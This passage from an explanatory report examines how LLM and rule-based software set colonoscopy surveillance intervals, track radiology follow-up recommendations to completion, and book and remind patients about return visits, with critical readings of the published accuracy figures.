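The rules apply only if the bowel was clean and the endoscopist saw all of it. Otherwise, the patient needs an early repeat examination, however few polyps the endoscopist found. Surveillance generally stops at about 75, or earlier if the patient is unlikely to live another ten years. For people with a limited life expectancy, BSG guidance is to weigh the possible complications of removing a polyp against the risk of a cancer that may never cause symptoms. A different guideline covers people with inherited bowel cancer syndromes.

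There is reasonable evidence that the criteria identify the right patients. In *Colorectal cancer risk following polypectomy in a multicentre, retrospective, cohort study*, Cross, Robbins and colleagues (2021) applied them to 21,318 people who had polyps removed at 17 UK hospitals, and followed them for a median of ten years. The criteria classed 71% as low risk. Without surveillance, bowel cancer was 25% less common in the low-risk group than in the general population, and 30% more common in the high-risk group than in the general population. However, no randomised trial had tested surveillance itself when the guideline came out, so a system that follows the rules perfectly may still not give the best date for the patient.

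### From two reports to a date

In an invented example, a 62-year-old woman has a colonoscopy on 10 March 2026. The endoscopist writes:

> Good bowel preparation, whole colon seen. Sigmoid colon: 12 mm polyp on a stalk, removed whole. Ascending colon: 6 mm flat polyp, removed whole. Rectum: 3 mm polyp, removed whole.

A week later, the pathologist writes:

> Pot 1, sigmoid: tubular adenoma, 11 mm, low-grade dysplasia, complete excision. Pot 2, ascending colon: sessile serrated lesion, 6 mm, no dysplasia, complete excision. Pot 3, rectum: hyperplastic polyp, 3 mm. No high-grade dysplasia or malignancy.

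A pot is the container that carries a sample to the laboratory. The software has to match each pot with the endoscopist's description, fill in the fields and apply the definitions.

| Field | Pot 1 | Pot 2 | Pot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Sigmoid colon | Ascending colon | Rectum |
| Size (endoscopist / pathologist) | 12 mm / 11 mm | 6 mm / 6 mm | 3 mm / 3 mm |
| Type | Adenoma | Serrated | Hyperplastic |
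| Dysplasia | Low grade | None | None |
| Completely removed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Premalignant? | Yes | Yes | No: rectal, 5 mm or less |
| Advanced? | Yes: adenoma of 10 mm or more | No | No |

The woman has two premalignant polyps and one of them is advanced, so she is a high-risk patient and her next colonoscopy is due on 10 March 2029. She will be 65, well below the age at which surveillance usually stops. The reports show no reason for a site check.

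A small change in either report can move the date by years. If the pathologist had found only normal tissue in pot 2, the woman would have one premalignant polyp and need no surveillance. In a patient with two small adenomas, software that overlooked the "no" in "no high-grade dysplasia" would class one of them as advanced and propose an unnecessary colonoscopy. If the woman had ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease with its own surveillance schedule, software that read only these two reports might miss the diagnosis.

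### A system that reads with an LLM and decides with rules

The NHS system of Zecevic and colleagues works through the same steps. Like MedDEx, it is a hybrid. Its LLM is Phi-4, a medium-sized open model from Microsoft that runs on the hospital's own server. It receives four prompts in turn:

1. Split the pathology report into pots.
2. Add the endoscopist's findings to the pot they belong to.
3. Rewrite each pot in a standard format.
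4. Extract the facts that the guideline needs.

The rule engine first raises an alert if the patient has cancer or more than ten polyps. It then discards samples that aren't polyps, counts the premalignant and advanced polyps, and returns the follow-up interval. It also compares the endoscopist's count with the number of specimens, because a polyp can break up on its way to the laboratory. If the engine counted two fragments of one large adenoma as two polyps, it would wrongly class the patient as high risk.

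The researchers tested the system on 100 colonoscopies from Guy's and St Thomas', an NHS trust (hospital organisation) in London, and 100 from Sandwell and West Birmingham. Three clinicians agreed on the correct answers for the London set, while one gastroenterologist provided them for the Sandwell set. Accuracy was 0.96 on the London set and 0.93 on the Sandwell set, but varied between types of answer.

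| Correct answer | London: cases | Precision | Recall | Sandwell: cases | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No follow-up | 63 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Site check | 23 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 35 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colonoscopy after 3 years | 9 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Alert | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy overstates the system's performance here, as it did for the missed thyroid tests, because a program that always answered "no follow-up" would have scored 0.63 in London. The system did less well on three-year dates. In London, 9 of the 12 it proposed were correct, and in Sandwell, 10 of the 13 were.

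Only one pattern of errors fits the London figures. Of the three patients with a wrong three-year date, two needed a site check within months and one needed no follow-up. A fourth patient, who also needed a site check, would have had no follow-up. These errors are more serious than an accuracy of 0.96 suggests, and a clinician who sees a proposed three-year date has good reason to check whether the doctor removed every large polyp completely.

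The perfect score for alerts is based on eight patients. With five cases out of five, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true values that fit the data) runs from 0.57 to 1.00, so the system could still miss a substantial share of such patients. A hospital would need results from far more cases before relying on the alerts.

Some errors probably begin with the size of the polyp. The LLM extracted the pathologist's measurement correctly for 99.5% of pots, but the endoscopist's for only 93.5%, and typing errors in the reports affected size more than any other field. The rule engine uses the endoscopist's figure over the pathologist's because tissue can shrink in the preservative. The British guideline recommends the pathologist's measurement unless the polyp came out in pieces. If the pathologist had measured the invented patient's adenoma at 9 mm instead of 11 mm, she would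 have no advanced polyp under the guideline and need no surveillance, but the engine would use the endoscopist's 12 mm and still give her a follow-up date in 2029. Someone therefore has to compare the engine's rules with the guideline.

The test patients also differ from those the system would be used for. The paper describes the London sample as random, but its average age was 69, compared with 57 for the trust's full set of reports, and 93% of the sample were White, compared with 52% of the full set. A random sample of 100 patients is very unlikely to show an age gap that large. Sandwell didn't share dates of birth, so the system skipped every rule that depends on age. The guideline's intervals assume that the bowel was clean and that the endoscopist saw all of it, but the paper's list of fields to extract includes neither.

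### Comparison with routine booking

To test whether the system would improve on what a hospital already does, which an accuracy score doesn't show, Zecevic and colleagues audited 127 consecutive London patients from 2021. A gastroenterologist read each patient's full electronic record, without seeing the system's output, and decided when the patient should have returned. The researchers compared this reference date with the system's proposal and with the appointment the patient actually had.

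They first set aside 32 patients, a quarter of the total, who belonged on other pathways because of bowel cancer, inflammatory bowel disease or other findings. The remaining 95 divide as follows.

| Compared with the reference | System's proposal | Routine booking |
|---|---|---|
| Same interval | 88 | 75 |
| Too early, or not needed | 4 | 7 |
| Too late, or missing | 3 | 13 |

The largest gain was in site checks, where the system matched the reference for seven patients and routine booking did so for two. Routine booking also left seven patients without a colonoscopy they needed, while the system left two. Among patients who needed no surveillance, the two were almost level, at 65 and 63.

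The 88 correct proposals come to 93% of the 95 patients, but only because a specialist had already removed the 32 patients for whom the system wasn't suitable. The system can't do this, because it read only the two reports and gave all 127 patients a recommendation. If its recommendations for the 32 were all unsuitable, it would have been right for 69% of the 127. The true figure may be higher, since a patient on another pathway can happen to need the same interval. A hospital that wanted accuracy close to 93% would need a person, or another reliable program, to read the history and sort the patients first.

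The reference is also the judgement of one person, who was an author of the paper. Specialists can disagree about borderline cases, and without a second reader we can't tell how often they would have disagreed here. A few changed verdicts would probably not eliminate the overall advantage of 13 patients, but they could greatly change the count of late or missing follow-ups, which is only three.

The comparison also favours the system because it sets the system's recommendations against the hospital's actual appointments. A doctor may have chosen the right interval and the patient may still have had a late appointment, for example because the clinic had no free slots, a shortage the system would have faced too.

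### When the LLM chooses the interval

An alternative is to give an LLM the rules and both reports and ask for the interval directly. In *Use of Large Language Models to Determine the Surveillance Colonoscopy Interval*, Acharya, Mehta and colleagues did this for 1,000 patients at two American academic centres, using GPT-4o and a prompt that set out the American surveillance rules. They ran the experiment ten times in early 2025, and the average accuracy was 94.6%.

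Accuracy was 95.8% for patients with one to three polyps and 88.2% for those with four or more. When there are more polyps, the model has more to count and more findings to match between the reports, and these patients often need to return soonest. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the mix of patients. In a clinic where half the patients had four or more polyps, the same model's accuracy would be about 92%.

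As Zecevic and colleagues point out, this 94.6% can't be ranked against the NHS system's 96% and 93%. The American and British rules offer different sets of answers. In the British tests, at least half the patients needed no follow-up, and a system gets all of them right if it can recognise that one answer. American doctors choose among several intervals of up to ten years, some of which are ranges. The patients and the reference standards also differed. Even without these differences, the NHS tests would have been too small to show which system is more accurate, since their confidence intervals run from 90% to 98% in London and from 86% to 97% in Sandwell, and both include 94.6%. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same reports, under the same guideline, with the same people deciding what was correct.

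The methods differ in how a clinician can check them. The NHS system, like MedDEx, records its facts in fixed fields, so a doctor who doubts a date can look up a fact such as a 12 mm adenoma in the report. If a model returns only an interval, the doctor has to work out the answer again from the beginning. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

The still earlier chatbots are only of historical interest. Amini, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing ChatGPT3.5 and Bard recommendations for colonoscopy intervals*, found that the free versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard agreed with a panel of specialists in 60.4% and 50.0% of 549 cases, respectively. Most of the errors were recommendations to return too early. Bustamante-Balén (2025), in *Between hype and hard evidence*, noted that both models were already outdated when the results appeared.

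### Copying a date that a doctor has already set

The systems that hospitals have used on the largest scale have a simpler task, which is to find the interval a doctor wrote in a report or letter and copy it into the field that triggers the patient's recall.

Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston needed such a system when it changed its electronic record software. Recall dates rarely transfer intact between systems, and many patients would have been given a default interval instead of their own. *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale* (Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-4 Turbo processed the records of 118,181 patients in about nine hours, at a direct cost of about $12,000. If a patient had both a procedure report and a letter, the system used the letter, because letters usually took the pathology result into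 account.

In an early test on 100 patients, the model's answers matched the clinicians' perfectly. On 326 new notes, its F1 score was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.92). Perfect scores from small tests, including those for cancer alerts in the NHS study, may therefore drop in larger ones.

The errors came from mistaking other numbers for the colonoscopy interval. For example, a letter might recommend a clinic visit in three months, a liver scan every six months and a stomach examination in two to three years, without mentioning a colonoscopy, and the model would take three months as the colonoscopy interval. An earlier version read "age 45" as an interval of 45 years. The team searched the full set for intervals shorter than six months or longer than ten years and found many such errors. But this search couldn't find wrong intervals within that range, such as three years instead of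 five. The system therefore attached a note to each date with the name of the source document and a request for the clinician to confirm the date.

NYU Langone Health in New York had a similar problem with reports that arrived from other hospitals, often by fax. Unless someone typed in the recommended date, the record defaulted to a return visit in ten years. *Leveraging Machine Learning and Robotic Process Automation* (Stevens, 2025) describes a workflow in which a machine-learning model finds the date and a software robot, which operates other programs much as a clerk would, enters it in the record.

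The team checked 690 reports by hand. The robot updated 188 records correctly and 3 wrongly, and it correctly left 74 unchanged because of a safety rule. Another 295 reports gave no date. In the remaining 130, the model missed the date, which is a third of all the dates it should have found. The team accepted this because a more sensitive version extracted more wrong dates, which they considered worse than missing ones.

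That choice is reasonable only if someone checks the reports the model can't date confidently. The workflow sends these to a queue for staff. If nobody works through the queue, a patient who should return in three years keeps the default of ten years, and nothing in the record looks wrong.

Nine rules stop the robot from changing a record in certain cases. For example, it doesn't replace a date that a clinician entered after the procedure, and it doesn't move an existing date later. If a report recommends a range, such as three to five years, the robot enters the earlier date. These rules reduce the risk of missing a cancer but lead to some unnecessary colonoscopies. Between October 2023 and the end of 2024, the workflow processed 16,563 reports and updated 4,512 records, or 27%. The workflow reads the colonoscopy report but not the pathology result, so some of its dates will need changing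 later.

Both hospitals' systems reproduce the doctor's decision, including any mistakes. Mohapatra and colleagues chose this approach to preserve what the clinician intended, but doctors often choose intervals that are too short. *Time trends in post-polypectomy surveillance guideline adherence*, an analysis of more than 90,000 colonoscopies, found that in 2020 only 1.6% of screening participants with low-risk polyps received the interval that European guidelines recommend. By November 2024 the figure had risen to 14.9%, and nearly all the wrong intervals were too short. A system that copied these dates would call most of the patients back years too early. A system that applied the guideline would correct this, but it could also overrule a doctor who had a good reason for the shorter interval. A hospital could run both systems and ask a clinician to review the cases where their dates differ.

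### Nurses, rules and the SCOPES trial

None of the results so far show what happens when staff use such a system in ordinary clinics. The nearest early evidence comes from *Development and Evaluation of a Surveillance System for Follow-Up After Colorectal Polypectomy* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2023). The software it tested, which predates the use of LLMs for this task, could apply five sets of national rules, including the British ones. Five Chinese gastroenterologists chose the correct interval for 78.1% of 105 patients on their own and for 98.7% with the software's help, in about half the time. A single expert decided which intervals were correct, and the doctors worked from written reports, not in a clinic.

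Wu and colleagues also had the software refer certain patients to a doctor, such as those with a poorly cleaned bowel or previous bowel cancer. Zecevic and colleagues criticise the long list of exceptions because it sends many real reports back to manual review. But a quarter of the patients in their own audit needed a different pathway, which supports keeping such a list.

*A Digital Health Approach to Improve Compliance With Surveillance Colonoscopy Guidelines* (Symonds, Laven‐Law and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for SCOPES, a trial in South Australia that will test a system in routine use. The trial builds on a programme in which nurses have worked out surveillance intervals by hand since 1999. Adherence to the guidelines rose from 37% to 96% under that programme, but reading every report takes a great deal of staff time.

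SCOPES uses software to extract the facts from the reports, then applies fixed rules from the Australian guideline to propose an interval. The rules use more of the patient's history than the NHS system does, including the two previous colonoscopies, other illnesses, family history and the quality of the bowel preparation. That should help with patients like the 32 in the London audit, if their history is in the record. The researchers plan to check the software against at least 5,000 reports that nurses have already processed.

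A nurse must approve every proposal. To guard against automation bias, the nurse works through a structured checklist before accepting an interval into the record. If the nurse and the software disagree, another nurse or a doctor decides, and the team records the reason. This safeguard depends on nurses still being able to work out an interval unaided. A later section covers how endoscopists can lose skills they hand over to AI.

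The stepped-wedge trial covers eight hospitals in five networks. All five begin with usual practice, and one switches to the new system every six months until all use it. Researchers can compare each network with its own past and use the networks still waiting to check whether care was changing anyway. The trial has about a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of follow-up intervals that match guidelines. With only five networks, though, an unrelated change in one of them, such as a new head of department, could noticeably affect the result.

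The main outcome is how often the software's intervals match a reference set of rules, which the researchers also derive from the Australian guideline. A good result would show that the software reads reports and applies the rules correctly. Evidence on whether patients benefit will come from the secondary outcomes, which include colonoscopies within six months of the due date, patients lost to follow-up, complications, and the number of cancers and advanced polyps found. These will take longer to interpret because the last network to join may use the system for only 12 months before the trial ends, and a patient given a three-year interval there won't have come back by then.

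## Finding missed follow-up and tracking it to completion

A correct follow-up date doesn't help a patient if nobody acts on it. In 2013, a 58-year-old man had a chest CT scan in the emergency department of Parkland Health, a hospital system in Dallas. The scan showed a worrying area in his lung that needed another scan after three months. He had several more medical visits, but nobody told his primary care doctor about the recommendation. When he came back 18 months later, he had widespread cancer, and he died within two months. According to Parkland Health's *2024 Application Summary for John M. Eisenberg Patient Safety and Quality Award* (2024), his death led the hospital to examine how it tracked such findings.

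### How a recommendation gets lost

A radiologist interprets the scan and reports to the doctor who ordered it. Park, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports*, explain that this doctor is typically responsible for any follow-up, while the radiology department usually doesn't know whether anyone has arranged it. An emergency doctor may never see the patient again. Many of the findings are incidental, meaning unrelated to the reason for the scan, so a doctor treating something urgent can easily lose track of them.

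*Analysis of Radiology Report Recommendation Characteristics and Rate of Recommended Action Performance* (White, Aronson and colleagues, 2022) traced 593 recommendations that radiologists at Beth Israel Deaconess made for primary care patients in 2018. Closing the loop means tracking a recommendation until someone carries it out or a clinician records why it isn't needed. The study also counted a loop as closed if the patient had refused or died. It found that 87.4% of the loops were closed and 75 were open. In 43 of the 75, everyone had agreed on a plan but nobody had ordered or scheduled it. Another 26 had no agreed plan, and in the other 6 the patient had cancelled or failed to attend. The reviewers considered 31 of the open loops a significant risk to the patient, typically because of a possible new cancer.

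How a radiologist writes the recommendation also seems to affect whether follow-up happens. At Beth Israel Deaconess, clinicians closed 88.6% of loops when the recommendation was in its own field and 63.6% when it was elsewhere in the report, though only 32 recommendations were elsewhere. More than 60% of the recommendations gave no time frame. In *Incidental Breast Findings on Chest CT*, Hui, Policeni and colleagues (2026) found that patients had the suggested breast imaging in 18 of 34 cases when the radiologist recommended it outright, and in none of 20 when the wording made it optional. However, another study they cite found no such difference, and some of the optional scans may have been less important.

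Estimates of how much follow-up is missed vary widely. *Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* estimates that 50–60% of American patients with incidental lung nodules (small spots on the lung) don't get the follow-up that guidelines recommend. White and colleagues' figure of 12.6% is much lower, perhaps because all their patients had a primary care doctor and because the researchers searched the full records for evidence that follow-up was completed.

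### The steps that close the loop

In an invented example, a man has a CT scan in March after a car accident. The report describes his broken ribs, then adds: "Incidental 7 mm nodule, right upper lobe. Recommend chest CT in 6 months." To close this loop, the hospital has to:

1. Detect the recommendation among thousands of reports.
2. Extract the test (chest CT), the due date (September) and the reason (a lung nodule).
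3. Check whether he has already had a scan that shows the nodule, perhaps at another hospital.
4. Name an owner, since the emergency doctor who ordered the first scan won't be following him.
5. Contact him, which a later section covers along with booking.
6. Book the scan.
7. Confirm that he had it, or record why he didn't need it.

Some programmes don't track follow-up to completion. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a lung cancer programme that counts patients with a "scheduled or completed" CT as successes, although a patient can miss a scheduled scan.

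A completed follow-up scan can also lead to a recommendation for another. The American College of Radiology (ACR) describes a patient in Kansas who had a 7 mm lung nodule in 2016 and returned for a scan six months later, as advised. The nodule hadn't changed, so the radiologist recommended another scan in 12 months. The patient never had it, and two years later a scan for abdominal pain revealed stage III lung cancer. A system that marked the case complete after the second scan would have missed this patient.

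### Detecting recommendations: the Parkland study

Parkland's first solution, in 2018, relied on radiologists to insert a set phrase into their reports, which put the patient in a queue for outreach staff. Because many recommendations lacked the phrase, Alex Treacher and colleagues at Parkland wrote instructions for Llama 3 70B, an open LLM from Meta, to find recommendations in the ordinary text. They published the results in *NEJM Catalyst* in February 2026. Morton's *AI accurately flags follow-up imaging recommendations* describes two tests. In a random sample of 10,000 reports, the LLM correctly flagged 513 cases and the set phrase 83. The team then ran a three-month silent trial, in which the system processed live reports without affecting care. Of about 120,000 studies, the LLM flagged 9,600 and the set phrase 1,145. The LLM also extracted details such as the test, timing and reason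 with 94% accuracy.

The sixfold gain in the first test is large enough to be convincing, but it came with false alarms. An accuracy of 98.7% on 10,000 reports means about 130 errors. Balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on reports with a recommendation and the accuracy on reports without one, was above 97%, so no more than about 26 of the errors can have been missed recommendations. The other hundred or so must have been false alarms, which puts precision at 80–83%.

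Precision may have been lower in the silent trial, where the LLM flagged 8% of studies, compared with a little over 6% in the test. If the true share of reports with a recommendation was the same in both, about 6,200 of the 9,600 flags were right, or 64%, and about 3,400 were wrong. An earlier version of the system, which Parkland Health tested on 1,000 studies, wrongly flagged 3.3% of the reports that needed no follow-up. At that rate, 120,000 studies would produce about 3,800 false alarms, which is close to 3,400. However, a change in the mix of scans could also explain the higher share of flagged studies.

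The study measured detection and did not show that more patients completed their follow-up. Treacher and colleagues call for research on that question. Radiology Business' *Large language model reads radiologists' notes to flag patients for follow-up imaging* credits the system with "more scheduled scans", but the trial was silent, so the system can't have produced them.

### Checking whether the scan has already happened

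A flag shows that a radiologist recommended something, and most patients will get it without extra help. Software that can't recognise a closed loop will therefore send staff after many patients who don't need them. When White and colleagues looked only at coded data, such as appointments and later scans, 183 of the 593 loops appeared open. The full records showed that 108 of those were closed, so a system that used coded data alone would have had a precision of 41%. According to free-text notes, a clinician had judged the recommended action unnecessary in 45 of the 108 cases and had done something else, such as referring the patient to a specialist clinic, in 28.

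Park and colleagues tested whether LLMs could match a recommendation to a later scan. Medical students read the reports of 586 patients who had a recommendation for a newly found lesion, and looked for the first scan that followed it up. They found one for 71.3% of the patients. Two students working separately agreed with an F1 of 0.846. GPT-4o, the best model, reached 0.832.

GPT-4o identified the recommended follow-up well only when the researchers gave it the recommendation and the sentence before it, rather than the whole first report. With the whole report, its F1 was 0.772, about the same as that of logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method. In one case, the radiologist had recommended an abdominal CT to examine spots on the spleen. The patient later had a chest X-ray for low oxygen, and GPT-4o classified it as the follow-up because both reports mentioned a lung problem.

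The more dangerous error is to decide wrongly that a patient has had the scan, because the system then marks the follow-up as complete and nobody looks again. GPT-4o's F1 of 0.832, which sounds close to human performance, doesn't show how often this happens. Its precision was 0.841 and its recall 0.825. If the 526 patients in the final test had the same share of completed follow-up as the full set, about 150 had none. These scores imply that the model counted the wrong scan as follow-up for nearly 60 of those patients, almost four in ten of the people a tracking system is supposed to find. A hospital should ask for this error rate separately.

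Griffin Health, a community health system in Connecticut, has a person check whether patients received follow-up. According to TechTarget's *Griffin Health combines AI & navigation in lung nodule follow-up program*, software searches the reports from more than 100,000 imaging studies a year and produces a daily list of patients with incidental lung nodules. A navigator, who is a trained radiologic technologist, then reads each patient's record. She can also search the state's health information exchange for care at other hospitals, which a program limited to Griffin's own reports would miss. If she finds no follow-up, she contacts the patient's primary care doctor, or the patient directly if there isn't one. This division of work is sensible, but TechTarget gives no figures for completed scans or cancers found that would show whether it succeeds.

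### Do more patients complete their follow-up?

The best evidence that tracking helps comes from one small randomised trial. Aunger, Yip and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to Improve Adherence to Clinical Guidelines for the Management and Follow-Up*, reviewed 31 studies of ways to improve follow-up of lung nodules, and only one of the tracking systems had been tested in a randomised trial. In that trial, software found recommendations in radiology reports and sent reminders when a scan was overdue. Of the 159 patients it tracked, 70% completed their follow-up, compared with 54% of the 116 patients who got a single text message. With so few patients, the true gain could be from about 4 to 27 percentage points.

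All 31 studies reported that their intervention worked, which is a reason for some doubt. The reviewers rated the risk of bias as serious or critical in 20 of the 21 non-randomised studies they assessed. After hospitals introduced tracking, completion ranged from 37% in one to 90% in another, while some hospitals without tracking already managed 65%. Part of the spread comes from definitions, since some studies counted any later scan as completion and others counted only a scan within a month of the due date.

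Tracking may also lead to earlier diagnosis. In a study of 2,856 patients, the odds of an early-stage lung cancer diagnosis were 24% higher with tracking. Radiologists tagged suspicious reports by hand, and a coordinator made sure that a team of specialists reviewed them, so the result supports tracking but provides little evidence about AI. The study didn't measure whether tracking reduced deaths.

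The ACR describes a programme at the University of Kansas Health System that tracks follow-up imaging. Radiologists dictate "#follow" into a report, and language software catches some of the cases where they forget. Nurses check the records and contact the doctor only once a scan is overdue, because doctors didn't want to hear from them earlier. In three years, the team tracked 18,267 findings. Nearly 2,500 patients completed their imaging as a result of the programme, and 2.8% of these patients avoided a missed or delayed cancer diagnosis. That is about 70 people, or one for roughly every 260 findings tracked. There was no comparison group, so some of the 70 might have come back in time anyway.

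Many flags lead to no recorded action. Radiology Business describes a system at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago that has run since December 2020, before LLMs were in common use. Over 13 months, it flagged lung findings in about 28,000 reports, or 5% of more than 570,000 studies, with a precision of 90%. Each alert let the doctor order the follow-up or select a reason not to. Doctors responded to nearly 5,000 alerts, and the system tracked just over 2,400 follow-ups to completion, about 8% of the flags. Some of the other scans weren't due yet, and doctors may have ordered some without using the alert. Even so, the system looks much less successful by its completion rate than by its precision.

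Parkland had an outreach team before it had the LLM, and the team's results suggest how useful the extra flags might be. In 2018 and early 2019, patients completed 42% of recommended scans on time without help, and 17% were overdue with nothing ordered. In 2022 the hospital created a dedicated bilingual team, which now completes 64–91% of the outstanding cases. That range isn't directly comparable with the 42%, which covers all recommendations rather than only those the team took on. Of 256 cases with a recorded outcome in 2024, 172 were stable, 11 were cancer and 8 led to surgery.

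### When an LLM decides what follow-up is needed

All these systems look for a recommendation that a radiologist has already made, so they can't help when the radiologist forgot to make one. An LLM could instead read the findings and propose the follow-up itself. In *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports*, Kaya, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested this in mid-2024 on 100 German CT and MRI reports, most of them for cancer patients. GPT-4o, a trainee radiologist and a specialist each proposed a scan and a date from the report's text, without a guideline attached. Two senior radiologists then rated the proposals without knowing whose they were.

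| | GPT-4o | Trainee | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing exactly right | 57% | 46% | 59% |
| Timing partly right, no likely harm | 39% | 29% | 31% |
| Timing wrong and potentially harmful | 4% | 25% | 10% |
| Right type of scan | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| Covered every condition that needed follow-up | 92% | 91% | 80% |

GPT-4o was clearly safer than the trainee on timing, but its advantage over the specialist could be due to chance. With only 100 cases, its true rate of potentially harmful dates could be close to 10%. It did worst on head and neck scans, where it gave the exact timing in 8 of 25 cases, perhaps because the guidelines for that region partly conflict.

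The right answer is also hard to determine because radiologists disagree about follow-up. Kaya and colleagues cite an analysis in which some radiologists were nearly seven times as likely as others to recommend it, after adjusting for differences in patients and scans. In a survey of 834 radiologists, only 35–61% of decisions about small lung nodules agreed with the main guideline. A different pair of senior radiologists might therefore have given GPT-4o a noticeably different score.

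The Parkland system, like the ones that copy colonoscopy dates, reproduces the doctor's decision, so even a perfect score would preserve the sevenfold variation. If two patients have similar nodules, the one with a cautious radiologist gets phone calls until the scan is done, while the one with a more relaxed radiologist never appears on the list. Better detection may widen this gap because it makes sure that people act on each recommendation. A hospital could compare how often each of its radiologists recommends follow-up before it automates the next steps.

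### About 105 flags a day

Parkland's 9,600 flags in three months average about 105 a day. Assuming a nurse needs 15 minutes per flag to read the record, decide whether the follow-up is still necessary and contact someone, that is about 26 hours of work a day. Patients who are hard to reach would take far longer. A team that worked only on weekdays would have about 148 flags a day, or 37 hours of work, enough for five full-time nurses. The set phrase produced fewer than 13 flags a day, or about three hours of work. The Kansas programme, with three full-time nurses, tracked an average of 17 findings a day.

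Staff would have much less work if they waited until a scan was overdue, as Kansas does. If 17% of Parkland's flags ended up overdue with nothing ordered, as in its early data, staff would have about 18 patients a day to pursue. The hospital would still have to check the other 87, either by paying for more staff time or by using software and accepting that errors in matching scans, like GPT-4o's, will wrongly drop some patients from the list.

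Eighteen extra patients a day could also add about 6,500 scans a year. Parkland performs more than 500,000 imaging studies a year, so the total would rise by only about 1.3%. Most of the added scans would probably be CT or MRI, though, and each abnormal result can lead to a specialist visit or a biopsy.

In *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* (Becker's Hospital Review), Luis Taveras of Jefferson Health in Philadelphia describes an AI system that searches the past year's MRI scans for possible neurological conditions. It finds more cases worth investigating than the team can handle. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care wants hospitals to work out, before they switch on a tool, how many extra specialists and appointments it will require. If there aren't enough, he would expand the clinic first.

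### Whom to call first, and whom to leave alone

A team that can't call everyone could start with the patients most likely to be harmed by a delay. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) reports a trial of this idea in breast screening. Software called Mirai used each woman's mammogram to estimate her risk of breast cancer over the next year, and flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms as high-risk. A hundred women accepted an offer of faster care. Doctors found cancer at a rate of 60 per 1,000 in this group, compared with 2.3 per 1,000 among women who weren't high-risk. The first rate is based on about six cancers, but the difference is big enough to suggest the ranking was useful.

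A follow-up team could rank its overdue patients in a similar way, for example by nodule size, smoking history and how late the scan is. But if new high-risk cases arrive every day, a patient near the bottom of the list may never reach the top, much like the patients in NYU Langone's unattended queue. A maximum waiting time for every patient would prevent that, if the hospital has enough staff to meet it.

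Some patients are better off without a follow-up scan, because CT exposes them to radiation and an unclear result can lead to more scans or a biopsy of something harmless. Of the 21 patients in Hui and colleagues' study who had breast imaging, 17 had benign or probably benign results, including one woman who had a biopsy. The other four had cancers their doctors already knew about. *Incidental pulmonary findings on CT in daily practice* cites a study of more than 5,000 people with lung nodules, in which the main guideline met its aims for only 51%. The guideline was meant to ensure that people whose risk of lung cancer was above 1% were investigated and everyone else was spared. The 51% included 91% of the people who had lung cancer, so the guideline seems better at catching cancers than at sparing people unnecessary scans.

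The choice of target therefore affects how staff treat these patients. If a hospital judges its team by the share of recommended scans that patients complete, a nurse has a reason to press for a scan that the patient's doctor considers pointless. Kansas lets its nurses drop a recommendation when the care team has found another explanation for the finding, and Northwestern's alert prompts the doctor to give a reason for declining follow-up. If the target counts these recorded decisions as closed loops, the team has no incentive to press for those scans.

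## Booking appointments, sending reminders and making follow-up calls

Most return visits are arranged less formally than follow-up scans. At the end of a consultation the doctor says "see me in six weeks", and then somebody has to find a slot, tell the patient and notice if the patient doesn't come. Software can do each of these jobs. Some systems also phone patients after treatment and recommend which of them a clinician should see again.

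### From a spoken plan to a booked slot

Ambient scribes record and transcribe the conversation between doctor and patient, and an LLM drafts the clinical note from the transcript. The conversation usually includes the care plan, so a tool can also draft the orders and follow-up appointments the doctor mentioned. The doctor then signs or changes them.

In an invented example, an English doctor raises the dose of a man's blood pressure tablets on Monday 2 March 2026 and says, "Have your kidneys checked in five weeks and see me the week after. If you get dizzy, ring us sooner." The tool should draft a blood test for 6 April and a visit to the same doctor for 13 April, and link the two so that nobody moves the visit ahead of the result. It shouldn't draft anything for the instruction about dizziness, which is advice to the patient. Because 6 April is Easter Monday, a public holiday, the test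 has to move by at least a day.

Speech is harder to work from than a letter. People correct themselves ("six weeks, no, you're away then, make it eight") and talk about their relatives' appointments. Doctors also say "come back soon" without giving a number, and the tool should then leave the field blank, because filling in a plausible number would be setting the interval itself. Missing a planned visit altogether is worse, because the doctor may not notice that it is absent from a tidy note. An easy safeguard is to read the drafted dates aloud before the patient leaves, since the patient also heard the plan and may catch a mistake.

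The booking software then looks for a slot with the right doctor, enough time, an interpreter if the patient needs one, and a date after the test result is due. If the doctor asked for a visit in six weeks but has nothing free until June, the software could book June, offer a colleague in April or pass the problem to a clerk. The right choice depends on why the doctor said six weeks. After a dose change the date probably matters more than the doctor, but for a long-standing illness seeing that doctor may matter more. The draft therefore needs a latest acceptable date as well as a target, and a person should review every visit the software can't book by then. The clinic could also count these visits to see where it is short of slots. The London colonoscopy audit couldn't separate such shortages from errors in the interval.

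Rebooking can lengthen a follow-up interval without anyone deciding to. If a patient due back six weeks after a dose change cancels on 10 April, and the software counts another six weeks from that day, he returns on 22 May, almost twelve weeks after the change. The software should keep the original due date and look for the slot nearest to it.

It also has to find out about the cancellation. Laverty, McCawley and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance*, watched staff at an English NHS trust phone patients about coming appointments. Patients often said they had already tried to cancel by phone or email and that nothing had happened. Some staff couldn't rebook appointments themselves, so they passed the request to a booking team, which then had to contact the patient again.

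### Checks before a message goes out

Weeks or months can pass between a booking and its reminder, and the patient's situation may change in that time, so the software should run its checks just before it sends the reminder.

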